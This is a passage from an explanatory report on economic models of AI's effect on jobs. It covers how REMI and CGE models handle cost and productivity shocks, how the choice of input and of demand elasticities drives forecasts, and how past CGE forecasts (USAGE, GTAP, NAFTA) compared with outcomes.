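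The $570 million figure is still useful. It means that workers lose about $600 a year each, which can matter more to them than a small change in the unemployment rate. The problem is expressing the loss as 9,500 jobs, because readers will picture layoffs and might expect it to appear in employment statistics, where nobody could find it.

A better solution is to put unemployment into the model. Hafstead and Williams do this for environmental regulation, using a CGE model they developed with Chen in 2018. In the model, employers and job seekers take time to find each other, so there is always some unemployment, and a policy can raise or lower it. They find that in the first 18 months or so, the effect on unemployment depends largely on how easily workers can change industry and how much work the policy shifts between industries. Both would matter for AI, because rapid adoption could affect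 office workers in many industries at once and leave them with fewer similar jobs to move to, whereas a law that adds slightly to costs moves few people. Hafstead and Williams also identify questions about jobs that current models cannot answer well.

### How a cost increase moves through REMI

REMI does not fix total employment. REMI groups its equations into five blocks.

| Block | Main results |
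| --- | --- |
| Output and demand | Sales, household spending, investment, government spending |
| Labor and capital demand | Jobs per dollar of output, desired buildings and equipment |
| Population and labor supply | Residents, migrants, share of people who work or look for work |
| Compensation, prices and costs | Pay, production costs, consumer and housing prices |
| Market shares | Each region's share of its own and other markets |

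The model solves each year's equations together, but the logic is easier to follow one step at a time. Suppose a state's insurance industry employs 50,000 people. It sells half of its output within the state, where it has 60% of the market, and half in the rest of the country, where it has 2%. An analyst raises its production cost by 1%, as the Common Sense Institute did for six sectors in Colorado.

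The cost equation adds up the industry's spending on purchased inputs, labor, capital and fuel, then multiplies the total by 1.01, the factor the analyst entered. This raises the insurers' costs by 1% without adding to anyone's sales. If insurers are paying lawyers and auditors to help them comply with a law, the analyst has to enter that additional work separately for it to appear in the model.

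Customers in REMI respond to a moving average of costs. If the average gives half its weight to the past, a 1% increase counts as 0.5% in the first year and 0.75% in the second. Each region's pull on a market is then its past output multiplied by

(current cost ÷ original cost)^(1 − σ)

with further adjustments for distance and the mix of products. Here σ measures how readily customers switch between regions, and REMI estimates it for each industry. With an invented value of 3, the full 1% cost increase reduces the state's pull by 2%. Its share of the home market falls from 60% to about 59.5%, and its share of the rest of the country falls from 2% to about 1.96%. The home market loss is smaller in proportion because customers have fewer competitors to switch to. Averaging the two halves, output falls by about 1.4%.

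The number of jobs is output multiplied by employees per dollar of output. If that ratio stays the same, the industry loses about 680 jobs. The input-output part of the model then reduces sales at the insurers' suppliers, and lower pay reduces household spending.

The ratio of employees to output changes slowly in REMI. The model uses Cobb-Douglas production, so when labor becomes cheaper relative to capital and fuel, firms want to use more of it. They can adjust only as they invest. If yearly investment equals 5% of the existing capital stock, firms close 5% of the gap between their current and desired labor per unit of output in a year. The ratio also follows a national forecast of employees per dollar of output in each industry. If that forecast does not include AI replacing insurance clerks, every state's baseline will omit it too, unless the user changes it.

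Pay responds to the employment rate, meaning the share of the labor force that has work, compared with its own recent average:

change in pay = α₁ × (employment rate ÷ its recent average − 1) + α₂ × (demand for the industry's occupations ÷ its recent average − 1)

The equation also includes a term for national pay trends. Nothing in the equation requires full employment. If the employment rate drops from 95% to 94% and stays there, pay falls for a while, but this downward pressure ends once 94% has become the recent average. Lower pay does help insurers recover some business by reducing their costs.

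Much of the remaining adjustment happens through migration. The migration equation includes relative pay, job prospects, the variety of goods on sale, and a constant for how attractive the place is. REMI's example is Florida, where people might accept 85% of average American pay. Because the equation describes a yearly flow, people keep leaving as long as pay or job prospects are unusually poor. Their departure raises the employment rate among those who stay and lowers housing prices, which makes the place more attractive again.

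Some of the feedback makes the loss worse. In REMI, employers are more productive when they can choose from a larger pool of specialists and suppliers. A hospital in Houston, for example, can hire a brain surgeon with exactly the right experience. When an industry shrinks, its customers have less choice and its workforce is less specialized, so costs rise a little further.

In the first years, a REMI forecast for one state should therefore resemble the table rows where wages adjust only partly, with some job losses and somewhat higher unemployment. Later, it moves toward the migration row, with fewer jobs and fewer people. How quickly this happens depends on the estimated parameters, so the sequence is easier to predict than the size of the loss.

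In national runs, the central bank's response constrains the labor market, a little like a closure does. Treyz simulated higher retail productivity using a setting called "Anticipatory Fed", whose name suggests that the Federal Reserve acts before the labor market has changed. The estimated effect of AI on national employment would then depend partly on REMI's assumptions about how the Federal Reserve behaves.

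### What users can and cannot inspect

REMI is a commercial product, but anyone can download its *Model Documentation*, which includes the equations, data sources and estimation procedures. Much of the theory also appeared in academic journals. The capital stock equations draw on a 1993 article by Rickman, Shao and Treyz, and the migration equations on work by Greenwood, Hunt, Rickman and Treyz.

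*Model Equations* defines σ and explains how REMI estimates it, but doesn't give a value for insurance or any other industry. It also leaves out the values of α₁ and α₂ and most of the migration coefficients. REMI lists separate papers for an older version of the model, including new estimates of housing price elasticities and adjustment speeds. Licensed users have access to more information through the software. The REMI guide for the 2024 version describes a screen for model parameters, a viewer for equations and a tool for tracing the connections between variables.

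Users can also update the employment, population and national economic figures in the baseline, and enter their own elasticities for housing prices. They also choose how to enter a new business. The "firm sales" input makes it compete with existing businesses. REMI gives the example of a subsidized grocery store in a region where people already buy 95% of their groceries locally, so most of its sales come from other local stores. Another input adds the sales without such competition, as a standard input-output model does. Two studies that use REMI can therefore rest on very different assumptions.

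OpenIGEM, a CGE model of the United States, was meant to be more open. Its developers planned to release the data and code together so that Environmental Protection Agency staff and the public could run it. They estimated its parameters from market data. Johansen's 1960 book offered something similar in print. It included a foldout table showing the effect of each of the 46 fixed variables on each of the other 86. Readers could look up how a rise in total employment would affect each industry's output, for example, but the table did not cover changes in the elasticities.

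A REMI user can share a complete forecast, but a colleague needs the same version of the model to open it. The software can also export only the inputs, in a smaller and more readable file. If analysts published that file with their studies, readers could see exactly what they had changed, even if they couldn't afford a license to rerun the model.

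## How is AI entered into a model, and how far does that choice decide the answer?

Input-output models, CGE models and REMI describe an industry by what it buys, how many people it employs, what it charges and how much it sells. None of them has an entry for AI. To forecast what AI will do to employment, an analyst has to change one of the quantities that the model does contain. The usual choices are:

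- general productivity (economists call it total factor productivity), so that the industry gets more output from the same workers, machines and buildings
- labor productivity, so that each worker gets more done while the machines stay as they were
- production cost, so that the product becomes cheaper to make with the same inputs as before
- investment, so that firms spend more on data centers, computers and software
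- the division of tasks, so that software does some of the work that employees used to do

Each of these describes something that AI plausibly does, but they can lead to opposite forecasts for the same industry.

### What a labor productivity gain does to jobs

Suppose AI lets every worker in an industry do 1% more, and the industry is too small to affect wages. Let *s* be labor's share of the industry's costs, with capital making up the rest. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

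Each worker does more for the same pay, so a given amount of work now costs 1% less. Labor is a fraction *s* of costs, so the product costs *s*% less to make. If competition lowers the price by the same percentage, customers buy *s*·η% more, where η is the price elasticity of demand.

Work has also become cheaper relative to machines, so firms use more of it. Its cost fell by 1% while the average cost of all inputs fell by only *s*%. Firms respond to that gap by using (1 − *s*)·σ% more work for each unit of output. But every unit of work now takes 1% fewer people. Adding these up gives

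percentage change in jobs per 1% gain = *s*·η + (1 − *s*)·σ − 1

With *s* = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, a 10% gain cuts jobs by about 5% if η is 0.5, because 10 × (0.3 + 0.2 − 1) = −5. If η is 2, the same gain adds about 4%. The number of jobs stays the same when η is 1.33. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the simplest version, in which labor is the only cost. The formula then becomes η − 1, so technology adds jobs whenever η is above 1.

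The choice of model fixes some of these numbers before the analyst enters anything. A standard input-output model doesn't respond to prices, so η and σ are both zero and jobs fall by the full 1%. REMI uses Cobb-Douglas production, which sets σ to 1 and reduces the formula to *s*·(η − 1). Under that formula, a law that makes workers less productive adds jobs wherever η is below 1, which is awkward for anyone using REMI to forecast the effects of AI regulation.

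The formula also takes wages as given, which is reasonable for one industry in one state. If AI raised productivity everywhere at once, wages would change too, and in a CGE model with fixed employment, the whole change in labor demand would appear as a change in wages.

### The same industry, entered differently

The table applies four of the five choices to that invented industry. Labor is 60% of the industry's costs, so a 10% labor productivity gain lowers costs by 6%. The general productivity gain and the cost cut are therefore also 6%. In the last row, software takes over a tenth of the employees' work and does it for 30% less than they cost.

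| What the analyst enters | Change in jobs if η = 0.5 | Change in jobs if η = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor productivity rises 10% | −5% | +4% |
| General productivity rises 6% | −3% | +6% |
| Production cost falls 6% | +3% | +12% |
| Software takes over a tenth of the work | −10% | −7% |

In the first three rows, customers get the same price cut and buy the same additional amount. The job numbers differ because the firm needs a different number of workers per unit of output. With general productivity, it needs 6% less of every input, including labor. With a cost cut, the number of workers per unit doesn't change, so a lower price can only add jobs. That describes a tax cut well, but it describes AI poorly if the firm saves money by employing fewer people.

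Automation removes jobs even when demand is elastic (η above 1). The firm saves only 30% on a tenth of its labor, so its product gets about 2% cheaper, which doesn't attract many customers. The elasticity of demand would have to be nearly 6 for the industry to keep all its workers, compared with 1.33 for the labor productivity gain.

Investment has no row because its effect on jobs doesn't depend on the price of the industry's product. Spending on servers and software supports jobs at their suppliers while it lasts, but it doesn't change the buyer's own staffing unless the analyst also enters a productivity gain. Investment data can help estimate that gain. In a lecture at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, the economist Jonathan Haskel used recent trends in software and related investment to estimate that AI would add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labor productivity growth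 in the United States, but only about 0.3 points in Europe.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's published forecasts, switching from an investment shock to a productivity shock made the projected national job loss up to almost eight times as large.

### What the evidence says about σ and η

Most estimates of σ come from ordinary machinery. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's work on the United States but cautions that the range does not cover AI. The few estimates that do involve AI measure different things. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and estimated a value of 0.25. Their figure describes how easily AI's output at one stage, such as writing code, can make up for human effort at the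 next, such as reviewing it, so it would be a mistake to apply it to an insurer's choice between clerks and computers.

The elasticity of substitution between labor and AI may not be constant either. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision, assuming that firms pay a fixed cost to train a system and a small cost each time they use it. It projects that by 2035 the technology will reach 23% of firms, which account for 60% of employment. Over that period, the elasticity falls from above one to below one, and labor's share of income falls and then recovers. A standard CGE model with a single σ would not capture that reversal.

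In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages if the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is below one divided by capital's share of income, and lowers them if it is above. If capital receives a third of income, the threshold is 3. The evidence the paper reviews puts the elasticity below the threshold, but that evidence can't include the AI systems of the next decade.

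In the formula above, σ matters less than η. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the effect of a 10% gain by two percentage points, whereas raising η from 0.5 to 2 changes it by nine.

η is also hard to measure, and it changes. Bessen (2019) estimates that demand for cotton cloth, steel and cars was elastic when these products were expensive and became inelastic as they got cheaper. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Later price cuts raised consumption less because customers already had enough cloth. An analyst therefore needs to know how much unmet demand is left for legal advice or insurance, and past data may not help much.

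Software is the best current test. According to *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026), output per American developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, but total software output grew by about 9.3% a year, so the number of developers rose. If cheaper production were the only reason for the extra output, η would be about 1.5. That is a generous estimate, because businesses would have wanted more software anyway, as they did in the two decades before ChatGPT.

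Other evidence fits elastic demand less well. Demirer and colleagues found many more new applications in four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in total use in the first three months after launch. Their data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where much of the extra demand could be. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that coder employment was still growing, but that its growth had slowed sharply since ChatGPT's release, and that a slowdown in the industries employing coders did not explain the change.

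*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates firms where AI workers compete with people for positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand, η, is 1.5, but by only 0.7 points when η is 4 and 0.3 when it is 8. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in each case, but when demand is more elastic, firms create new positions for it. At an η of 1.5, the labor productivity formula would have predicted a small gain in jobs. The simulation gives a different result because AI takes over whole positions, which is closer to the last row of the table.

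### One state alone, or every state together

When insurers in a single state cut prices, people buy more insurance and some also switch from insurers in other states. The elasticity of demand, η, is therefore larger when one state adopts AI alone than when all states adopt it together.

Suppose 50 equal states share a national insurance market that employs 1 million people, 20,000 in each state. If all insurers cut prices by 1%, Americans buy 0.5% more insurance. If only one state's insurers do so, customers switch between states with an elasticity of 3, the value in the earlier REMI example. The elasticity facing a single state is a weighted average of the two, with its own market share as the weight:

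0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 3 = 2.95

With the same *s* and σ as before, a 10% labor productivity gain in that state alone raises its insurance employment by about 9.7%, or 1,900 jobs. Insurers in the other 49 states lose about 0.3% of their sales and 2,900 jobs. The country loses 1,000 insurance jobs overall, though the state's own study would correctly report a gain.

If every state commissioned the same study, each would forecast 1,900 more jobs, and the 50 forecasts would add up to about 97,000. But if all the states adopt AI, no state gains customers at another's expense, η is 0.5, and the country loses about 50,000 insurance jobs. Each forecast is right for a state acting alone, but they can't be added up because each assumes that the other 49 states don't adopt AI.

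In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm expects to take market share by automating more than its competitors, but when they all automate equally, the gains cancel. A state model can account for this cancellation only if the analyst also changes conditions outside the state. CGE modelers sometimes do this. For example, Lennox and Dixon's *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (2026) raises foreign demand for Australian exports to allow for AI adoption abroad. The equivalent in a state study would be to lower out-of-state competitors' costs by at least as much as their likely AI adoption would.

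### What a single productivity number leaves out

Many economists who study automation start from tasks instead of jobs. Rinehart (2025), in *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, gives the example of a truck driver, who also loads and secures cargo, checks paperwork, does safety checks and talks to dispatch. A new technology usually changes some of these tasks, and the employer then decides how to regroup the rest.

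The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned this idea into a formal framework with separate effects on the demand for labor. When software takes over a task, firms no longer need people to do it (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks that software can't do (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks for people, such as checking an AI system's output, which restores some of the demand for labor.

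A single productivity number mixes these effects together. In the last row of the earlier table, software took over a tenth of the work, and output per worker in that industry rises by about 12% because fewer people produce slightly more. If η is 2, an analyst who saw only that figure and entered it as a labor productivity gain would forecast about 5% more jobs, but the industry loses 7%. Official statistics would show the same 12% whether software took over some of the work or made workers more productive.

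CGE modelers enter AI in different ways. According to Lennox and Dixon, Filippucci and colleagues enter it as a productivity gain in each sector, while Bekkers and colleagues set the share of automated tasks in advance. Lennox and Dixon's own model lets firms choose between unaided workers, workers with AI and full automation for each task, depending on cost. All three approaches need assumptions about how good AI will be at the tasks. In Lennox and Dixon's model, those assumptions affect the results more than the conventional elasticities do. The model also leaves out new tasks, so it can't show any jobs they would create.

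An average exposure score also leaves out how AI's gains are spread across a job's tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that firms' demand for an occupation drops as AI becomes able to do more of its tasks on average, but drops less if AI affects only a few of them, because workers can move their effort to the others. Two occupations with the same average score could therefore fare quite differently. Firms that adopted AI also grew, and the overall effect on employment was modest. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add that AI saves more when the steps it can do follow one another, because a person doesn't have to take over in between.

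The GitHub study shows how hard it is to choose which number to enter. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI coding tools, including agents that work on their own, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people still having to review and combine what AI writes. In the invented industry with η at 0.5, entering the 30% as a labor productivity gain removes about 12% of jobs, and entering the 180% removes about 40%. The release figure is the better choice because customers buy finished software, but most studies of AI measure something closer to commits.

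### How large is the gain?

To estimate how productivity gains in individual tasks affect the whole economy, economists often use Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when one activity becomes slightly more productive, total productivity rises by the gain multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. If an activity accounts for 5% of GDP and its costs fall by 10%, total productivity rises by 0.5%. Firms will also rearrange production, but for a small change this adds almost nothing, because they were already using the cheapest mix of inputs they could find.

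Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied Hulten's theorem to AI by multiplying the share of GDP in affected tasks by the average cost saving on those tasks. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split this calculation into four factors and replaced three of Acemoglu's values with ones based on their own reading of the evidence.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, baseline | Aghion and Bunel, highest values |
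| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of those where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labor cost saved on them | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added in exposed work | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |

Aghion and Bunel's baseline estimate is almost ten times Acemoglu's because the two use different inputs, not because either made an arithmetical mistake. The inputs differ by a factor of three for exposure, a little over two for profitability, and about one and a half for cost savings. None of these differences is large by the standards of the field, but multiplied together they turn a barely noticeable effect into a substantial one.

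The inputs are weak. The 60% comes from a measure based on workers' abilities, while Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from ratings of individual tasks. The 23% is an estimate for computer vision at the prices of the time, which Acemoglu applies to AI in general. Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50% by assuming computing costs fall by 22% a year. The cost savings come from a few early studies of writing, customer support and coding. Acemoglu left out the coding study, which had the largest gain, because its task was so narrowly defined.

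Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, found an even larger difference between Acemoglu's estimate and one based on how people use Anthropic's AI models. Both estimates put the share of wages exposed to AI at 18–20%, but their results differed about sixteenfold. Laboratory experiments suggest that AI makes tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. People presumably use AI for the tasks where it helps most, so the usage figures are probably too high for the average exposed task. The laboratory figures may now be too low, because most of the experiments tested early chatbots and code-completion tools.

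With speedups that large, the theorem itself becomes unreliable, because it applies to small changes. Let *h* be the share of the economy's work that AI speeds up, β the speedup and ε the elasticity of substitution between that work and the rest. Then

new output ÷ old output = [(1 − *h*) + *h*·β^(ε − 1)]^(1/(ε − 1))

If *h* is 0.2 and AI makes the affected work 1.25 times as fast, output rises by 4.4% when ε is 0.5 and by 5% when ε is 2, so the elasticity hardly matters. If AI makes that work 10 times as fast, output rises by 34% when ε is 0.5 and by 180% when ε is 2. When tasks are poor substitutes, the slow ones limit total output, as code review did for the developers on GitHub.

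Recent estimates of task-level gains also vary widely. A review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put typical gains at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments. Gains for whole firms look smaller so far. Lennox and Dixon cite a study by Aldasoro and colleagues in which European firms that adopted AI became 4% more productive on average, with no significant change in employment in the short run. People can also misjudge their own gains. In a trial that Rinehart describes, 16 experienced programmers believed early-2025 AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%.

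Hulten's theorem gives a productivity figure but no jobs figure, so an analyst who starts from it still has to choose η, the elasticity of demand. Suppose an industry's general productivity rises over ten years by Acemoglu's 0.7% or by Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%. With η at 0.5, the industry loses 0.35% or 3.4% of its jobs. With η at 2, it gains 0.7% or 6.8%. The choice of η therefore determines whether the forecast is a gain or a loss, while the productivity estimate affects only its size.

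## How accurate have general equilibrium forecasts been when checked?

A CGE model can be wrong about the baseline or about the effect of a policy. The baseline is much easier to check, so most of the evidence on accuracy is about baselines. Nearly all of that evidence is about output or trade, and economists have rarely checked the employment forecasts.

### Forecasting 503 American products

The most detailed check of a baseline is by Dixon and Rimmer (2009), in *Forecasting with a CGE model*. They used only information available by 1998 to forecast the output of 503 goods and services from 1998 to 2005 with USAGE, a model of the United States that CoPS developed with the U.S. International Trade Commission.

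Such a forecast needs assumptions about how technology and tastes will change, and no statistical agency publishes these. Dixon and Rimmer got them from a historical simulation, in which the modeler supplies recorded purchases, outputs and prices, and the model calculates the changes in tastes and technology that would explain them. Normally the modeler supplies tastes and technology, and the model calculates what people buy and what firms produce.

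In simplified form, the calculation for households is

change in taste = change in purchases − income effect − price effect

Suppose households bought 2% more of a product over several years while their incomes rose 10% and its price rose 5%. With an income elasticity of 0.8, the higher incomes should have raised purchases by 8%. With a price elasticity of −0.6, the higher price should have cut them by 3%. The model therefore predicts a 5% rise and treats the 3-point shortfall as a change in taste. The actual simulation for 1992 to 1998 showed tastes shifting away from newspapers, tobacco and bowling centers and toward boats and cable television.

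The change in taste is whatever the model can't otherwise explain, so it also includes the effects of errors in the data and the elasticities. Historical simulation can therefore help find these errors. In early runs, Americans seemed to be turning against nearly all food. Dixon and Rimmer suspected that their income elasticities for food were too high, and the apparent shift disappeared when they lowered them. But the simulation matches recorded output exactly whatever the elasticities are, so an error shows up only if the implied changes look implausible.

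For the forecast, Dixon and Rimmer assumed that most of these trends would continue. They took economy-wide figures, including total employment, from official forecasts published by 1998.

On average, the forecasts differed from actual 2005 output by 18.9% of actual output. That is large, since GDP grew by only 21.6% over the whole period. But growth varied widely by product. Output of slippers fell by 66%, output of computer peripherals rose by 218%, and only 151 of the 503 products grew within ten percentage points of the average. Extending each product's trend from 1992 to 1998 would have given an average error of about 33%, so the model's error was 42% lower.

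Extending the full trend is a fairly weak benchmark, though. Across the 503 products, those that grew 10 points more in the first period grew only about 4.5 points more in the second, on average. Halving every trend would probably have given better forecasts, and Dixon and Rimmer did not test the model against a rule like that.

The model's largest successes and failures show what it adds to a trend.

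| Change in output, 1998–2005 | Actual | USAGE forecast | Past trend extended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railroad equipment | −9% | +2% | +90% |
| Electron tubes | −14% | +114% | +189% |
| Commercial fishing | −13% | +36% | −22% |
| Motion pictures | +7% | +44% | +8% |
| Asbestos products | −40% | +51% | −14% |

Railroads increased their investment by 156% between 1992 and 1998. In the USAGE model, this left them with plenty of equipment and a low return on it, so they bought little more. Extending the trend meant forecasting that the boom would continue. The same reasoning would apply to data centers if their returns fell after years of heavy building.

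The asbestos forecast failed because it assumed that car and aircraft makers would continue to increase their use of asbestos per vehicle, as the historical simulation implied they had from 1992 to 1998. Dixon and Rimmer noted that even in 1998 a forecaster could almost certainly have foreseen that asbestos use would fall. The earlier rise surprised them, and they thought the output data behind it might need rechecking.

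### What better inputs would have done

Dixon and Rimmer then replaced the assumptions, one group at a time, with what actually happened.

| Inputs set to their true values | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9% |
| Economy-wide and energy figures | 17.7% |
| Also trade | 11.6% |
| Also technology and tastes | 4.6% |
| All inputs | 0% |

The order makes little difference. If technology and tastes come before trade, the error falls from 17.7% to 11.3%, and then with trade to the same 4.6%. Technology and tastes therefore account for roughly a third of the original error, and trade for another third.

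The last row has to be zero because the "true" technology and tastes are the values that made the model reproduce the record in a second historical simulation, for 1998 to 2005. The exercise shows which inputs matter most, but it can't show that the model's equations are right.

Dixon and Rimmer's test shows that a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model depends on its user for a forecast of technology. They had six years of detailed data for every industry, but wrong guesses about technology and tastes still caused about a third of the forecast error. An analyst forecasting the effects of AI has to forecast technology too, from a much shorter record.

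In 1998, the official forecasts for the whole economy implied that GDP would grow by 15.4% by 2005 and employment by 9.4%. GDP actually grew by 21.6%, but employment grew by only 7.8%, so output per worker rose by about 13% instead of the expected 5%. If AI raised productivity faster than expected, a baseline could also underestimate output growth and overestimate job growth.

USAGE's errors could also be larger for jobs in individual industries than for output, because the number of jobs depends on both output and output per worker, and the forecaster can be wrong about each.

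Trade was hard to forecast because past growth barely predicted later growth. A product's export growth from 1992 to 1998 explained only 3% of the variation in its export growth over the next seven years, and the figure for imports was 7%. Annual imports of butter ranged from almost nothing to about $130 million. Trade is probably even harder to forecast in state models, since a larger share of a state's output crosses its borders and there are few records of trade between states.

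### What a forecaster could have known in 1998

In *Error Reduction Strategies for the 1998-2005 USAGE Forecast*, Mavromatis and Griffith (2011) examined the 20 products with the worst errors and asked whether research in 1998 would have prevented those errors.

Information available at the time would have improved several of the forecasts. Electron tubes went into television sets and computer monitors, and the model assumed that manufacturers would keep using more of them. But notebook computers already had flat screens by 1998, and projections from as early as 1990 showed sales of liquid crystal displays overtaking sales of tubes before 2000. When Mavromatis and Griffith removed the old trends, forecast growth for tubes fell from 114% to 23%. For fishing, they pointed to a 1996 law against overfishing, which made a 36% increase in the catch unlikely. For motion pictures, faster internet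 connections and the example of music suggested that piracy would hurt sales.

Research would not have improved the forecasts for mining and drilling. The model forecast that oil and gas drilling would shrink by 15%, but it grew by 45%. Official forecasters expected the price of imported oil to rise by 12% relative to other prices, but it rose by 309%.

Even where research helped, it barely reduced the average error across the economy. When Mavromatis and Griffith made adjustments for 37 products, including all 31 in textiles, clothing and footwear, the error fell from 18.9% to 17.8%. It fell to 16.1% when they also assumed that technical progress in those industries would stop adding to output. These figures are probably too favorable, because Mavromatis and Griffith chose the products knowing which forecasts had failed, while a forecaster in 1998 would have had to research all 503 products.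 They concluded that a large improvement would probably need many industry specialists.

The clothing forecast shows how much a bad baseline can distort an estimate of a policy's effect. USAGE forecast that clothing output would grow by 16%, but it fell by 48%, leaving the industry at less than half its forecast size. Even if a study using this baseline had correctly estimated that a tariff cut would eliminate 10% of clothing jobs, it would have greatly overstated the number of jobs lost. In a 2007 study of import restraints, the U.S. International Trade Commission reduced this problem by allowing for the expected decline of textiles, clothing and sugar.

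### The same method with a global model

The method did much worse when *Baseline validation with the GTAP model* (Dixon and Rimmer, 2023) applied it to the world economy. GTAP is a global CGE model with a database compiled by researchers in many countries. Dixon and Rimmer estimated trends in technology and tastes from 2004 to 2014, then used them to forecast the value of output in 58 industries and 13 regions for 2017. They gave the model each region's actual growth in GDP, population and employment.

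| Method | Average error after three years |
| --- | --- |
| GTAP with detailed trends in technology and tastes | 33.9% |
| GTAP without those trends | 31.9% |
| Past growth extended, with no model | 34.4% |

The detailed trends made the forecast slightly worse, and the model was barely more accurate than a simple extrapolation. Dixon and Rimmer called the errors "large and unsatisfactory". They measured error a little differently than in the USAGE test and forecast dollar values, which also move with prices and exchange rates, so the percentages in the two tests aren't directly comparable.

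Part of the failure seems to come from the data used to judge the forecasts. In the GTAP database, the output of Mexico's housing sector fell from $124 billion in 2014 to $3.3 billion in 2017. Dixon and Rimmer examined 45 cases with suspiciously large swings and found signs of incompatible data in 27. They regard better data as the most likely source of improvement, and they may be right. But until someone repeats the test with corrected figures, the evidence that the method works comes mainly from one country and one seven-year period.

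### Forecasts for states and metropolitan areas

Forecasts for smaller areas have a longer record. West (2003) reviews it in *The Status of Evaluating Accuracy of Regional Forecasts* and reserves the term "forecast" for cases where the forecaster knows nothing about the period being forecast. Researchers often estimate a model without the last few years of data and then "forecast" those years. West calls this a post-sample test, because knowledge of those years may have influenced the choice of model, and the data may include later corrections. The USAGE and GTAP exercises are also post-sample tests by this standard, since Dixon and Rimmer ran them several years after the events.

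The oldest evidence is about population forecasts. In 1954, White compared detailed projections of state populations, built up from births, deaths and migration by age group, with simple rules such as assuming past growth would continue. The detailed method was not clearly better. Errors were larger for longer forecasts, small states and states with high recent migration. West found that nearly five decades of further research had not changed these conclusions much.

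This matters for REMI, in which much of the long-run change in a state's employment comes through migration. However, West's review did not cover REMI or CGE models. Its employment forecasts come mostly from econometric models, which estimate relationships from past data and usually take a national forecast as an input.

*Assessing the historical accuracy of regional economic forecasts* (West and Fullerton, 1996) examined published forecasts for 19 Florida metropolitan areas over seven years that included a full business cycle. The econometric models forecast employment better than simpler methods for the first five quarters, but most of this advantage disappeared between the sixth and tenth quarters. Errors in the national forecasts did not make the local ones much worse.

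Lenze studied five-year forecasts for Florida's 67 counties. The employment forecasts made good use of the information available at the time, meaning neither recent growth nor an independent forecast could have predicted their errors. The population forecasts were biased and left out available information. Forecasts were more accurate for larger counties and less accurate for counties with many retirees.

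These studies suggest that a state's baseline should be fairly reliable for about a year and much less reliable over the five to ten years that AI studies usually cover. Forecasts for small counties should be the least reliable.

### What the models predicted for NAFTA

The best-known check of a policy forecast concerns the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* compared CGE results from four modeling teams. The teams predicted that Mexico, the smallest economy, would gain the equivalent of 2% to 5% of GDP, the United States about 0.1%, and Canada nothing.

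Kehoe's *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003) compared three prominent models' forecasts of NAFTA's effects with the trade data. Brown, Deardorff and Stern had modeled all three countries, Cox and Harris had modeled Canada, and Sobarzo had modeled Mexico. Kehoe found that the models "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade. Brown, Deardorff and Stern had predicted that Mexican exports would rise by 50.8%, but exports rose by 140.6% between 1988 and 1999.

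The models also failed to predict much of the pattern across industries. Kehoe's method for judging the pattern is to calculate the correlation between predicted and actual changes and to fit the line

actual change = *a* + *b* × predicted change

If a model's predictions were perfect, *a* would be 0 and *b* would be 1. For bilateral trade by industry, the predictions had little correlation with what happened. Extending the comparison to 2009 did not improve the models' record.

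Kehoe's main explanation is that trade grew strongly in products that the countries had hardly traded before. The usual Armington approach cannot produce this, because it scales existing trade up or down. Suppose Americans buy $1 million of a Mexican product, removing a tariff cuts its price by 10%, and the Armington elasticity is 3. Sales rise to about $1.4 million. If Americans initially bought none, sales remain zero however high the elasticity is. Models of AI adoption face a similar problem, because a table based on 2017 data records almost no purchases of generative AI services, so even a large percentage increase leaves those purchases tiny.

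Kehoe also concluded that models need to account for changes in productivity to predict changes in the whole economy. This fits the USAGE result, where wrong guesses about technology and tastes caused about a third of the error.

CGE models have done better in other tests. In a keynote address summarized by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kehoe cited Spain's entry into the European Union as a case where such models did well, and argued that international trade was the part economists did not understand. When economists later ran GTAP on data from before NAFTA, its results were also much closer to the actual changes in trade than those of the original studies. But a run made after the event is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

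### Was it the forecast of NAFTA that failed?

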